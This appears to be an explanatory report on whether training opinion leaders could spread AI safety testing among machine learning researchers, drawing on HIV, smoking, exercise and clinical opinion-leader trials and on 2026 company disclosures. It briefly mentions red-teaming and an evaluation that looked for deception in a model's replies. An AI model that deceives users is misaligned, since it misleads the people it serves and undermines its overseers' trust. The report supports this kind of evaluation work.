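# Seeding opinion leaders to spread safety evaluation among machine learning researchers: what network intervention trials predict

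## What is opinion-leader seeding, and which safety evaluation practices might it spread?

Opinion-leader seeding is a way to spread a practice through a group by training a few members and relying on them to pass it on to their contacts. An opinion leader is a person whose advice or example others in the group follow, with or without formal rank. A seed is one of the first people to get the training or take up the practice. The method is attractive because a programme can pay to train ten people and hope to change the behaviour of a hundred. Most experience with it comes from public health. It is an open question whether it could also spread safety evaluation, the testing of AI systems for harmful behaviour, among the people who build those systems.

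One large test of seeding took place in the Copán region of western Honduras. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017) describes the plan to compare "network targeting algorithms", rules that use a map of who knows whom to pick the people a programme should reach. The trial covered 176 villages, and educators counselled households for 22 months on the health of mothers, newborns and children, according to *Social network structure and depression by gender in rural Honduras*, a later study using the same survey data. The researchers wanted to know how far the advice would spread through the whole population. A mother who learns a better way to care for a newborn may tell her sister, who may tell a neighbour no educator visited.

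A machine learning laboratory can take the place of the village in this example. A trainer teaches two of its thirty researchers to run a standard set of safety tests on a model before publishing it. One of them gives her test script to the colleague at the next desk, who runs it on his own model and later brings it to a project with another university. The two trained researchers are the seeds, the colleague is a contact of a seed, and his collaborators are contacts of a contact.

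### Ties, leaders and effects

Network researchers call each connection between two people a tie. *Social Network Analysis for Program Implementation* (Valente, Palinkas and colleagues, 2015) lists the usual ways of finding ties: surveys, email exchanges and joint authorship. A person's degree is the number of ties they have, and their in-degree is the number of others who name them as a contact. The two can differ because contact is not always reported by both people. In the paper's example of a 37-person organisation, member 15 reported knowing member 36, but member 36 did not report knowing member 15, so member 15's answer adds one to member 36's in-degree and nothing to member 15's.

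Joint authorship is mutual and has no such direction, so a map of AI researchers drawn from their papers shows only how many co-authors each person has (their degree). A trainer who wants to know whom researchers turn to for advice has to ask them. A researcher with a high degree is also not necessarily an opinion leader. A professor may have fifty co-authors but no influence on how any of them tests a model, while the doctoral student who maintains the group's code may decide how everyone in the group does it.

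A seeding programme can change behaviour along two routes. The direct effect is the change in the people who receive the training. Spillover is the change in people who did not receive it but have ties to those who did. If seeds make up a share *s* of the group, the average gain across the group is

*s* × direct effect + (1 − *s*) × average spillover,

counting the spillover as zero for anyone the practice never reaches. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that seeds are 10% of the group, that training raises the share of seeds who use the practice by 40 percentage points, and that use among everybody else rises by 5 points. The average gain is then 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 points, more than half of it from people whom nobody trained. Without any spillover it would be 4 points, and the programme would amount to a small training course. An assessment that looked only at the trainees would report 40.

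Spillover is hard to observe because similar people tend to form ties with each other, a tendency called homophily. Suppose a survey found that researchers who run safety tests usually have co-authors who run them too. The co-authors could have influenced each other, but it could just as easily be that people who already cared about safety sought each other out and would have run the tests anyway.

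A cluster-randomised trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning whole groups, such as villages or hospitals, to conditions. If trainers instead chose people at random within a single village, untrained people would learn from their trained neighbours. Both would improve, and comparing them would hide the spillover that the programme was meant to produce. Oles, Alexander and colleagues (2024) report a cluster-randomised trial from Honduras in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*.

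### Knowing, approving and using

Adoption here means actual use, because a researcher can know of a practice and approve of it without ever using it. The gap between approval and use can be large even among experts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, the field's standard test sets. These developers said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and user feedback. Several also did not know whether anyone else used the benchmarks they had built.

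Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' professional networks and social media can't show how common this is. But these five clearly knew about benchmarks already, so a campaign that only told such people about them would change nothing. Some had reasons for their doubts. One thought companies publicised benchmarks partly for public relations, and another found many of them "quite lacking".

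Effort also hinders adoption. *Diffusion of treatment in social networks and mass drug administration* studies village volunteers who bring medicines to people's homes and must visit every household repeatedly. Volunteers whose friends had strong ties to one another offered treatment to households at a higher rate. The researchers attribute this to the volunteers' need for constant reinforcement, which a close circle of friends was better able to give. If they are right, training alone is not enough to make even a seed adopt a practice.

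Valente and colleagues distinguish between choosing a programme, delivering it faithfully and sustaining it over time. A team that runs a safety benchmark for one paper to satisfy one reviewer has used the benchmark, but may not run it on the next model.

### Safety evaluation, red-teaming and safety benchmarks

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can do something harmful, or tends to do it. Ability and tendency require different tests. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, describes examples of both. To test ability, OpenAI asked its GPT-5.5 model to find the faults in 52 biological laboratory procedures, with three questions on each, and compared its answers with those of twelve people with doctorates. To test tendency, OpenAI looked for deception in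 the model's replies to prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT use.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for some kind of harmful behaviour. HarmBench, a well-known example from 2024, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, among other things. Because the items and the rule stay the same, two teams can compare their scores. But published items end up in the training data for later models. One developer told Li and colleagues that a test prompt stays valid only until somebody shares it.

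Red-teaming is more open-ended. Attackers look for faults by trying to make the system misbehave, and they can change their approach when an attempt fails. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe what the model could contribute to a weapons project. Such exercises can find faults that a fixed set of tests would miss, but their results are hard to compare across models. Red-teaming probably also spreads differently from benchmarks, because a colleague can copy a benchmark's code in an afternoon, while red-teaming is more like a craft that people learn by working with someone who practises it.

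### Four practices that could spread

Evidence of these practices appears in papers and code, and in model cards and system cards, which are specific to AI. A model card is a short description of a model's abilities, limits and risks that developers publish with the model. A system card is a longer report that usually accompanies a major release and contains the results of the developer's safety tests.

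| Practice | Who can decide to adopt it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Running a safety benchmark before publishing a model | A single author or engineer with access to the model | Scores in the paper or model card; a test script in the code repository |
| Red-teaming before release | The project team, or a company's safety team, since it takes staff time and can delay a release | A passage in the paper or system card on who attacked the model, how, and what worked |
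| Inviting outside testers | The company or institution that controls access to the unreleased model | Names of the testers in the system card; the testers' own reports |
| Reporting methods and failures | The authors, for a paper; the company, for a system card | Test settings, numbers of attempts and failed cases in an appendix, system card or repository |

A seed can spread a practice only to people who are free to adopt it. An engineer who admires a colleague's habit of benchmarking can copy it the same week, but can't give outsiders an unreleased commercial model. In a university group that trains its own small models, one team may control all four practices. In a large company, people much more senior than those a seed would normally talk to decide on the last two.

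OpenAI controls much of the outside testing of its models. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its longest-serving outside tester had two to three weeks of continuous access before release. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from that period, and the company has the final say on what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its own documents. Even an outside tester who believes in reporting failures may therefore be unable to report them.

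Legislators have also begun to make part of the decision for the largest developers. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require, or will require, these developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These requirements apply to a handful of companies and don't affect most machine learning researchers.

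### How common the practices were in 2026

In-house testing was common but far from universal among the best-known developers in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute examined the flagship models of nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June. Five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) reported tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. The institute found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and no details of any from Z.ai.

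Outside testing was rarer. The first four of those five companies documented it, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none. OpenAI's outside tests, though done before release, finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute found no mention at any of the nine of independent experts checking the quality of a company's own safety evaluations.

These counts rest on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Benchmark scores raise the same doubt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, compared the published results of seven popular models. Almost all the developers reported scores on the standard tests of ability. On nine benchmarks for safety and responsible behaviour, most entries were empty, and only Claude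 Opus 4.5 had scores on more than two. Laboratories do test internally and red-team, as Stanford HAI points out, but they seldom publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Low reporting of benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how much testing they do.

The gaps are wider for AI agents, products that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. The index counted only material about the agent itself, so an agent built on a thoroughly tested model could still be recorded as having neither. This rule is strict but reasonable, because tools and memory can make an agent behave in ways the bare model does not.

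Traces can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. In January 2026, 99.6% of them had a model card and 75.2% had fields on safety. By that count, safety reporting looks close to normal practice.

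The content of the fields is evidence against this reading. Many contained only a general warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. A researcher can paste in such a sentence without running any tests. If a seeding programme measured its success by the number of completed safety fields, it would count that sentence as an adoption. A test script in the repository, with its settings and raw results, is much harder to produce without running the tests.

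Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity barely predicted how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance. Cards from the same developer resembled each other. Those for Meta's and Google's models contained many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen family contained few. The differences therefore probably come from each developer's house style rather than from user demand. A respected colleague might change that style, or a company might set it by rule.

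## Has training popular people changed health behaviour in communities?

The method's reputation comes largely from a trial in gay bars in the American South. *HIV risk behavior reduction following intervention with key opinion leaders of population* (Kelly, St. Lawrence and colleagues, 1991) describes what happened in one small city after the researchers trained popular men to recommend safer sex to their friends.

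The researchers randomly chose Biloxi, Mississippi, for the intervention and used Hattiesburg, Mississippi, and Monroe, Louisiana, for comparison. Bartenders at the gay clubs named the most popular customers, and these men attended four 90-minute sessions. *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)*, an older summary by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, lists what the sessions covered. The leaders first learned how HIV spreads and which common beliefs about it were wrong. They then learned to make a friend aware of the threat, stress that changing his behaviour can prevent AIDS, and use themselves as the example. They practised in role plays, tried it in real conversations, and came back to discuss how those had gone.

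Each leader agreed to have at least 14 such conversations. He might tell a friend at the bar that he kept condoms nearby and avoided sex when drunk, and suggest that the friend do the same. To start conversations, he wore a button with an ambiguous logo that matched posters on the walls. According to CDC's *Popular Opinion Leader (POL)* (2022), a newer review of the evidence, each leader also agreed to recruit another leader.

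The share of men surveyed in Biloxi's gay clubs who had had unprotected anal sex in the previous two months fell from 36.9% before the programme to 27.5% afterwards. Condom use rose by 16% relative to its starting level. Little or nothing changed in the other two cities.

Some of this must be spillover, if the result is real. *Using opinion leaders to address intervention gaps in concussion prevention* lists training 15% of the target population as a core element of the method. Suppose leaders made up 15% of the men surveyed in Biloxi, started out no different from the rest, and all gave up unprotected sex. Their own change would account for about 5.5 of the 9.4 percentage points, and the other 4 or so would have to come from untrained men.

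There are reasons to doubt this result. Only one city received the programme, which is why CDC does not give the study its top grade, and anything else that changed behaviour in Biloxi in those months would look like an effect of the leaders. The researchers did not follow the same men over time, so a change in who went to the bars would also look like a change in behaviour. And men who had just heard from popular friends that safer sex was normal may have become less willing to admit to unsafe sex. Kelly's team later ran the programme in the two comparison cities, at staggered times, and saw the same pattern in all three. That makes a local coincidence much less likely, but it doesn't address the possible bias in the self-reports.

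A randomised trial in eight pairs of small cities followed in 1997. Kalichman (2010), in *Social and Structural HIV Prevention in Alcohol-Serving Establishments*, reports that unprotected anal sex fell by 30% and condom use rose by 50%. These results come from only four of the pairs, because the programme coincided with a change of season in the other four. The researchers also excluded men who were passing through or had an exclusive partner, about a third of those surveyed. Kalichman, who had worked on the 1991 study, thinks the trial mostly replicated it. The CDC thinks the exclusions were too large for the trial to count even as "good" evidence, its second-highest grade.

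### The five-country trial

A much larger test by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) ran from 2002 to 2007 in 20 to 40 venues in each of five countries. *Popular opinion leaders add no benefit to intensive HIV prevention*, a report by the HIV news service aidsmap, lists the venues as markets in China, wine shops in India, poor neighbourhoods in Peru, trade-school dormitories in Russia and villages in Zimbabwe. The researchers matched the venues in pairs, randomly chose one of each pair to have trained opinion leaders, and followed 18,147 people for two years.

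Risky sexual behaviour fell by about a third both at venues with leaders and at venues without them, according to *Results of the NIMH collaborative HIV/sexually transmitted disease prevention trial* (NIMH Collaborative HIV/STD Prevention Trial Group, 2010). New infections were also about equally common in both.

But the people at the venues without leaders also received a good deal of help. Everyone in the study could get condoms. At the start, after one year and after two, everyone also had a 45-minute interview about their sexual behaviour, tests for HIV and other infections, and counselling, with treatment for those who needed it. A comparison group that gets its own programme is called an active comparison arm. A trial with such a group measures only what the leaders add to that programme, which can be nothing even when leaders would work well alone.

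In an invented example, 60% of people take risks. Leaders alone would reduce that to 45%, and counselling alone would reduce it to 40%. Adding leaders to counselling would leave it at 40%, because the leaders persuade only people whom counselling would have persuaded anyway. The trial would then show no effect from the leaders. A health service that couldn't afford counselling might drop the leaders as useless, although they would have cut risk-taking by a quarter.

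The NIMH group suggests that something like this happened. The trial cannot show whether it did because, as aidsmap points out, it did not compare leaders alone with intensive counselling and testing. Every venue had at least one of the two, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the services. Some people may also have admitted to less at their third interview than at their first.

The results give some reason to doubt the explanation. Two thirds of the risky behaviour remained after the fall, so the leaders still had plenty to change. The size of the fall also varied between countries, from 11% to 64%, yet the leaders made no measurable difference to it in any country. Where behaviour improved by only 11%, the counselling can hardly have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. This is not decisive, because a result for one country is less certain than the total. New cases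 of genital herpes were rarer at the leaders' venues in China and Russia, but with five countries and several infections to compare, two such differences could easily be chance.

A trial in Zimbabwe gave its comparison group less help, which makes for a better test. As Kalichman describes it, researchers randomly assigned twelve beer halls either to a peer programme or to a standard prevention message and condoms. Men in the peer programme trained for three days and then talked to their friends about HIV for 15 months. Unprotected sex fell by 11.8 episodes per man in their halls and by 15 in the comparison halls, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the trained men had volunteered rather than being picked for their popularity, so the trial counts more against peer education in general than against opinion leaders.

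### Results outside American gay bars

The method may work only in places like the one where it began. In a small American city, Kalichman notes, bars may be the only place where gay men can socialise, so a few popular regulars can reach nearly everyone. Big cities offer more places to meet. Elford, Bolding and Sherr (2004), in *Popular opinion leaders in London*, accept the evidence from small US towns but report that British trials failed to reproduce it. The British programmes worked with gym users in London and bar-goers in Glasgow, according to aidsmap's *‘Opinion leader’ campaign in young black gay men achieves significant reductions*. Defenders of the method replied that these programmes left out many of its core elements.

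*Social network interventions for health behaviours and outcomes* (Hunter, de la Haye and colleagues, 2019) provides the widest comparison, reviewing 37 studies with 53,891 participants. It reports results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds with the programme divided by the odds without it. Here a ratio above 1 favours the programme. In Biloxi, the share of men avoiding unprotected sex rose from 63.1% to 72.5%, which is an odds ratio of about 1.5. The same ratio would add fewer percentage points to a rare practice, raising it from 10% of people to about 14%, for example.

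The review includes these trials of programmes to reduce unprotected sex. The results are from six to twelve months after the start, except for Glasgow, where only the last follow-up is available.

| Participants | Design | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Men in small US cities, 1997 | Randomised | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) |
| Women in low-income US housing, 2000 | Randomised | 1.43 (1.06–1.94) |
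| Young men who have sex with men, Russia and Bulgaria, 2005 | Randomised | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) |
| Roma men, Bulgaria, 2006 | Randomised | 2.39 (1.30–4.38) |
| Men who have sex with men, Russia and Hungary, 2015 | Randomised | 1.68 (1.21–2.33) |
| Gay men, London, 2001 | Not randomised | 0.85 (0.57–1.28) |
| Gay men, Glasgow, 2002 | Not randomised | 1.22 (0.79–1.89) |

(The first and third rows are identical to the last digit, which may be a copying error in the review.)

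The method has also worked outside American gay bars, but Hunter and colleagues rated six of these seven studies at high risk of bias. The exception is the 1997 trial, which lost half its cities.

The pooled results suggest that these programmes improved sexual health, with an odds ratio of 1.46 within six months (interval 1.01 to 2.11) and 1.51 at six to twelve months (1.27 to 1.81). There was no clear effect on risky drug use. These averages cover several kinds of programme, including some that worked with whole groups. Programmes that recruited individuals for their place in the network did better, with an odds ratio of 2.09 for sexual health within six months. But that estimate comes from only three trials, the ones from Russia, Bulgaria and Hungary, all at high risk of bias.

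The 37 studies do not include the NIMH trial, which had a third as many participants as all of them combined and found no benefit. The pooled ratios are therefore probably higher than a new programme would achieve.

### Smoking and exercise in schools

The best evidence for the method comes from British schools. ASSIST (A Stop Smoking In Schools Trial), published in 2008, involved more than 10,000 pupils. Researchers trained influential pupils aged 12 and 13 to discourage smoking among their friends. Hunter and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as low. The odds ratio for not smoking was 1.31 within six months, 1.25 within a year and 1.19 at the last follow-up. The effect was small and shrank over time, but it lasted for more than a year. If 10% of pupils would otherwise have smoked, these ratios imply that just under 8% did so at first and about 8.5% at the last follow-up.

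The gain is also a little less certain than it looks from the review's narrow intervals for all three ratios. The review calculated many of its ratios from simple counts of people. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, and ignoring this makes an interval too narrow.

Several teams then tried the same idea on exercise. Most of the early trials raised activity, but later ones did not. In the Netherlands, van Woudenberg, Bevelander and colleagues (2018) used smartphones to train influential pupils to promote exercise to their classmates (*A randomized controlled trial testing a social network intervention*). The trial had only 190 pupils, and its odds ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.54 to 1.51) is consistent with either a useful effect or a harmful one.

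The team's simulations were more encouraging. In *Identifying Influence Agents That Promote Physical Activity*, Van Woudenberg, Simoski and colleagues (2019) built a model from the friendships and activity of pupils in 26 school classes. Over a simulated year, activity rose more with seeds at the centre of the class network than with random seeds. But the model assumes that active pupils make their friends more active, so it can compare seeds but can't test whether activity spreads between friends. Long, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also build peer influence into their model in *Survey-calibrated agent-based modeling of peer targeting for promoting physical activity among adolescents*.

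Real classes did not behave like the simulated ones. In *Testing a Social Network Intervention Using Vlogs to Promote Physical Activity* (2020), Van Woudenberg, Bevelander and colleagues asked the most central 15% of pupils in some classes to make video blogs about exercise. Other classes watched the same videos, made by pupils they didn't know, and the remaining classes got none. Pupils watched their classmates' videos about 16 times in the week, compared with 7 times for strangers' videos, and liked their classmates' videos far more. They also came to think of their classmates as more active. But their own step counts rose no more than those of other pupils, and five weeks later the classes without videos had gained more.

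The researchers had taught the pupils to make videos but not to influence their friends, and thought this might explain the result. A larger English trial makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the PLAN-A intervention*, Jago, Tibbitts and colleagues (2021) adapted the ASSIST method for girls of 13 and 14 at 20 schools. The 18% of girls with the most nominations had three days of face-to-face training and then encouraged their friends for ten weeks.

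Five to six months later, motion sensors recorded 2.84 fewer minutes of weekday activity per girl at these schools than at the others (confidence interval from 5.94 fewer to 0.25 more). A pilot at six schools had found a gain of 6.1 minutes. Jago and colleagues concluded that the programme should not be rolled out.

It is unclear why the training changed smoking but not exercise. Perhaps it is because teenagers often smoke together, so a friend's opinion matters when they decide whether to smoke, whereas exercise takes time and effort day after day. If that is the reason, the exercise trials are the more relevant precedent for AI researchers, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour also takes time and effort.

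### More conversations, same behaviour

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Game Changers, a Social Network Intervention* (Bogart, Matovu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured separately whether trained people talked to their contacts and whether the contacts then changed. The researchers recruited 210 people living with HIV at a clinic in Kampala, Uganda. A randomly chosen half attended eight group sessions on coping with stigma and on persuading others to use condoms and get tested. These seeds were ordinary patients who had not been selected for their influence. The researchers also enrolled 599 of the participants' friends, relatives and other contacts.

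The training led people to talk more about prevention. Six months after the start, trained participants had discussed it with 55% of the contacts they named, compared with 30% in the untrained group. But HIV testing rates were nearly the same. Among contacts without HIV, 72.0% of those tied to a trained person had been tested recently, compared with 72.2% of those tied to an untrained person. Over the full 18 months, the odds ratio for testing was 0.97. Consistent condom use was somewhat more common among contacts of trained people, but the difference could have been due to chance.

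Bogart and colleagues then looked only at the contacts of trained people. Those who had talked with the trained person about prevention were more likely to have taken a test than those who had not, with an odds ratio of 1.78. This comparison is not randomised, because people choose whom to talk to about HIV and may well choose those already willing to listen. The researchers also had to remove 76 contacts from the study because one data collector had enrolled people without adequate consent or had possibly invented their answers. They checked the remaining data directly with participants.

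HIV testing rose steeply in both groups, from under half of the contacts to more than 70% in six months. The untrained participants received only their usual care, unlike the active comparison arm in the NIMH trial. But the researchers asked every contact about HIV testing at each survey, which may have prompted some of them to get tested. If so, even a survey can change behaviour and hide part of a programme's effect.

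Peer programmes often increase discussion without changing behaviour. *Peer Education and Peer Counselling for Health and Well-Being*, a review of reviews, describes a review of 13 studies of sexual-health education by peers. Most of the programmes improved knowledge, attitudes and intentions, but overall they did almost nothing to improve behaviour.

### When leaders refuse

All these programmes recruited people who agreed to promote the practice. But opinion leaders can also turn a practice down, and others may notice. Miller and Mobarak (2013), in *Learning about New Technologies Through Opinion Leaders and Social Networks*, studied this by offering one of two new cooking stoves in each of 42 villages in Bangladesh. The first stove had a chimney that took smoke out of the kitchen, and the second burned fuel more efficiently, a benefit that was harder to see.

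In each neighbourhood the researchers identified three leaders through group discussions: a major landowner, a politician or village elder, and a highly educated resident. In 60 of 126 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, they offered the stove to these leaders first and told the other households what the leaders had decided. On average this made no difference to orders, but the effect depended on the leaders' decisions. Compared with neighbourhoods where the leaders disagreed, other households' orders for the efficient stove were 14 percentage points higher where all three leaders ordered it and 28 points lower where all three refused it. For the chimney stove, refusal lowered orders by 22 points and acceptance had no effect.

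Miller and Mobarak suggest that villagers gave more weight to a leader's rejection of the stove than to a leader's acceptance. The leaders were richer and better educated than most, so a stove that suited them might not suit everyone, but a stove that even they rejected was probably no good. The experiment can't prove this, because the leaders' decisions weren't randomised. Where leaders disliked the stove, their neighbours may have disliked it independently. The researchers adjusted for the stove's local popularity, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

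The leaders' choices also mattered less by the time households had to pay. Several weeks had passed between order and delivery, and villagers had seen some of the stoves in their neighbours' homes.

Seeing other people's stoves put many households off buying one. A year after the first round, the researchers offered stoves to households that had not been in it. Each stove owner a household knew made it 10 percentage points less likely to buy. The efficient stoves in particular had often broken or fallen out of use. The researchers had randomly chosen some villages for half-price stoves in the first round, so people there knew more stove owners. They used this difference to separate influence from similarity. Their estimate may overstate the effect, because everyone paid half price in the second round. Households in the other villages were therefore paying less than their neighbours had, and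 might have bought more for that reason alone.

Even so, the experiment points to a risk for any seeding programme in machine learning. Li and colleagues interviewed benchmark developers who avoid published benchmarks, and researchers who learn of this may avoid them too. A trainer who seeds a poor benchmark could also make researchers less willing to try the next one.

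## Have opinion leaders changed what doctors and nurses do?

Doctors and nurses resemble machine learning researchers more than bar-goers or villagers do. They train for years, keep up with a technical literature and work for institutions that set rules, and many have firm views about how to do their job. Hospital trials also usually avoid the HIV trials' reliance on self-reported behavior, because medical records show what staff did.

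Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Local opinion leaders*, reviewed 24 randomised trials for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Twenty of the trials took place in the United States or Canada, and most were in hospitals. In a typical trial, researchers surveyed staff to find out which colleagues they learned from, then recruited those colleagues to promote a practice backed by good evidence, such as giving aspirin after a heart attack. In the 18 trials with usable data on how often staff followed the practice, the median gain was 10.8 percentage points (interquartile range 3.5 to 14.6).

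### What a gain of 10.8 points means

The reviewers calculated each gain by subtracting the gap between the two groups before the programme from the gap after it. One trial in 27 American hospitals promoted giving steroids to women about to give birth prematurely, to help the baby mature. The share of women who got them rose from 32.9% to 68.3% in the hospitals with leaders, and from 33.0% to 57.6% in the others. The gain was 10.8 points, the same as the overall median. Without the comparison hospitals, the leaders would have appeared to produce a gain of 35 points.

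Many trials measured several outcomes, so the reviewers usually took the median outcome within each of those trials and then the median across trials. An early trial on rheumatoid arthritis had 14 usable outcomes, ranging from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 38, and the reviewers counted it as a gain of 17. The overall figures for each trial ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 42.

The reviewers also split the trials by what they compared:

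| Comparison | Trials | Median gain (points) | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, with or without other measures, against any alternative | 18 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Leaders alone against nothing | 5 | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Leaders alone against one other measure | 2 | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Leaders plus other measures against the same measures | 5 | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
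| Leaders plus other measures against nothing | 10 | 10.25 | 0.6 to 15.75 |

In these trials, gains of around 10 points were ordinary and gains far above 15 were rare. The interquartile range describes how much past results varied, not the margin of error around one true effect. A quarter of the results were below 3.5 points, and nobody has worked out which features of a programme put it in that quarter. The possible gain also depends on how many patients already get the treatment. A hospital that follows a practice for 90% of its patients cannot gain 10.8 points, and in many of the trials a third or more of patients were getting the treatment before the leaders began.

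The median also gives a small trial as much weight as a large one. The median of 9.15 points for leaders alone is poor evidence for what a respected colleague can achieve in person, because it is the result of one small trial that relied on faxes. The five trials had results of −5, 4.5, 9.15, 13 and 17 points. In the middle trial, five specialists put their names to a one-page summary of the evidence, which the researchers faxed to patients' doctors. Most doctors got one fax. The trial had 171 patients and two outcomes, a gain of 18 points for one heart drug and 0.3 for another. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the 9.15 is their average.

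The lowest of the five results, the loss of 5 points, came from a trial in which nurses tried to reduce epidural use in childbirth. Epidurals may have been more common in the leaders' hospitals at the start, and many women want one whatever the nurse thinks.

The fourth row of the table is the most useful for a seeding programme. Both groups in those trials got the same lectures, feedback or other help, and only one group also had leaders, so the difference between the groups is what the leaders added. Flodgren and colleagues think this comparison may come closest to the leaders' true effect, and it has the smallest median, 7.1 points. The five results were −2, −0.75, 7.1, 13 and 25. In contrast, the trial with the 42-point gain, in maternity hospitals in Argentina and Uruguay, combined leaders with workshops, practical training, individual visits, reminders and feedback. Any forecast based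 on the 10.8-point figure therefore includes the effect of a good deal of such additional help.

The quality of the trials does not seem to explain the gains, since the median was 11.5 points in trials with a low risk of bias and 11.0 in the rest. The reviewers could not check whether trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. If some had, the medians would be too high. The reviewers point out that other Cochrane reviews found smaller medians for other methods: 4.3 points for feedback on performance, 5.6 for educational visits and 2 for printed material. But those figures come from different trials of different practices, and many of the opinion leaders used the same methods themselves, so the comparison does not establish that leaders work twice as well as visits.

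Whether patients benefited is much less certain. Only three trials reported yes-or-no patient outcomes that the reviewers could assess. In the South American trial, heavy bleeding after birth fell by 45% relative to the comparison hospitals. A trial on rectal cancer surgery found almost no difference in how often the cancer came back, and a trial on breastfeeding found similar rates in both groups. Similarly, more AI researchers might run a safety benchmark without their models becoming any safer. None of the 24 trials reported what the leaders cost.

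### Vaginal birth after a caesarean

Only two trials in the review compared opinion leaders directly with another method. One, by Lomas and colleagues (1991), concerned pregnant women in Canada who had previously had a caesarean. A guideline recommended that more of these women attempt a vaginal birth (a "trial of labour") instead of having another planned caesarean.

The researchers randomly assigned 16 counties to three groups and then picked one hospital in each county. All 76 participating doctors received printed material about the guideline. Eight hospitals got nothing more. Doctors at another four also got audit and feedback, meaning somebody checked their records and told them how they were doing. At the last four, doctors named influential colleagues in a survey, and one leader per hospital promoted the guideline for a year through formal teaching and informal conversation.

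The results two years after the start, as Flodgren and colleagues report them, favoured the leaders:

| Share of eligible women who had | Printed material only | Audit and feedback | Opinion leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial of labour | 28.3% | 21.4% | 38.2% |
| A vaginal birth | 14.5% | 11.8% | 25.3% |

The leaders' 10-point lead in trials of labour over printed material alone is less impressive than it looks, because the hospitals with audit and feedback had about 7 points fewer than those with printed material. Feedback is unlikely to have put doctors off the guideline, so groups this small can probably differ by that much by chance. The result for vaginal births is stronger, since the leaders' hospitals were 11 points ahead and the other two groups were close together. The original analysis did not properly allow for the similarity of patients within a hospital, so the reviewers gave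 no significance level for either result.

The leaders also had few people to persuade. The four hospitals had 19 doctors, or about one leader for every five doctors. A leader could talk to every colleague several times in a year, and the practice did not have to spread any further. The trial is evidence that a respected colleague can change what a small team does, but not that the team's contacts elsewhere would do the same.

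### Drugs for heart attacks

Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) ran a larger trial in 37 community hospitals in Minnesota. They wanted doctors to give more heart-attack patients life-saving drugs: aspirin, beta-blockers (which slow the heart) and thrombolytics (which dissolve clots). They also wanted doctors to stop giving lidocaine as a precaution, because it could do harm.

The researchers first collected records of 2,409 patients from 1992 and 1993. A survey then identified an opinion leader at each of 20 randomly chosen hospitals. For seven months, these leaders held group discussions, advised colleagues informally and revised their hospital's treatment protocols. They explained the evidence, showed how their hospital compared with others and discussed barriers to change. The remaining hospitals received feedback on their performance by post. The researchers then collected records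 of another 2,938 patients from 1995 and 1996.

The leaders clearly increased aspirin use. Among eligible elderly patients, it rose from 77% to 90% in the leaders' hospitals and fell from 80% to 77% in the others. Beta-blocker use rose from 49% to 80% with leaders and from 60% to 78% without, a difference in gains of 13 points. This is weaker evidence that the leaders had an effect, because their hospitals started 11 points lower and the two groups finished almost level. The starting difference was not statistically significant, but it was nearly as large as the 13-point gain. The leaders may have sped up a change that was coming anyway, or their hospitals may have had more room to improve.

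Leaders made no difference to the use of the other two drugs. Lidocaine use fell by about half in both groups, so doctors were abandoning it without any leader's help. Thrombolytic use did not rise. Nearly two thirds of the eligible patients who did not receive one were over 85, had other serious illnesses or had reached hospital at least six hours after a heart attack. Soumerai and colleagues conclude that it is harder to increase the use of a riskier treatment in frail patients. If the same holds for safety evaluation, leaders would find it easier to spread a quick benchmark than a red-teaming exercise that could delay a release.

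We cannot tell from the trial how much of the effect came from the opinion leaders' persuasion and how much from the revised protocols. A doctor who gives aspirin because the protocol now calls for it is following a rule, even if an opinion leader wrote it. This matters for machine learning because many researchers who might act as seeds in a company have no power to rewrite its procedures.

### Why some leaders changed nothing

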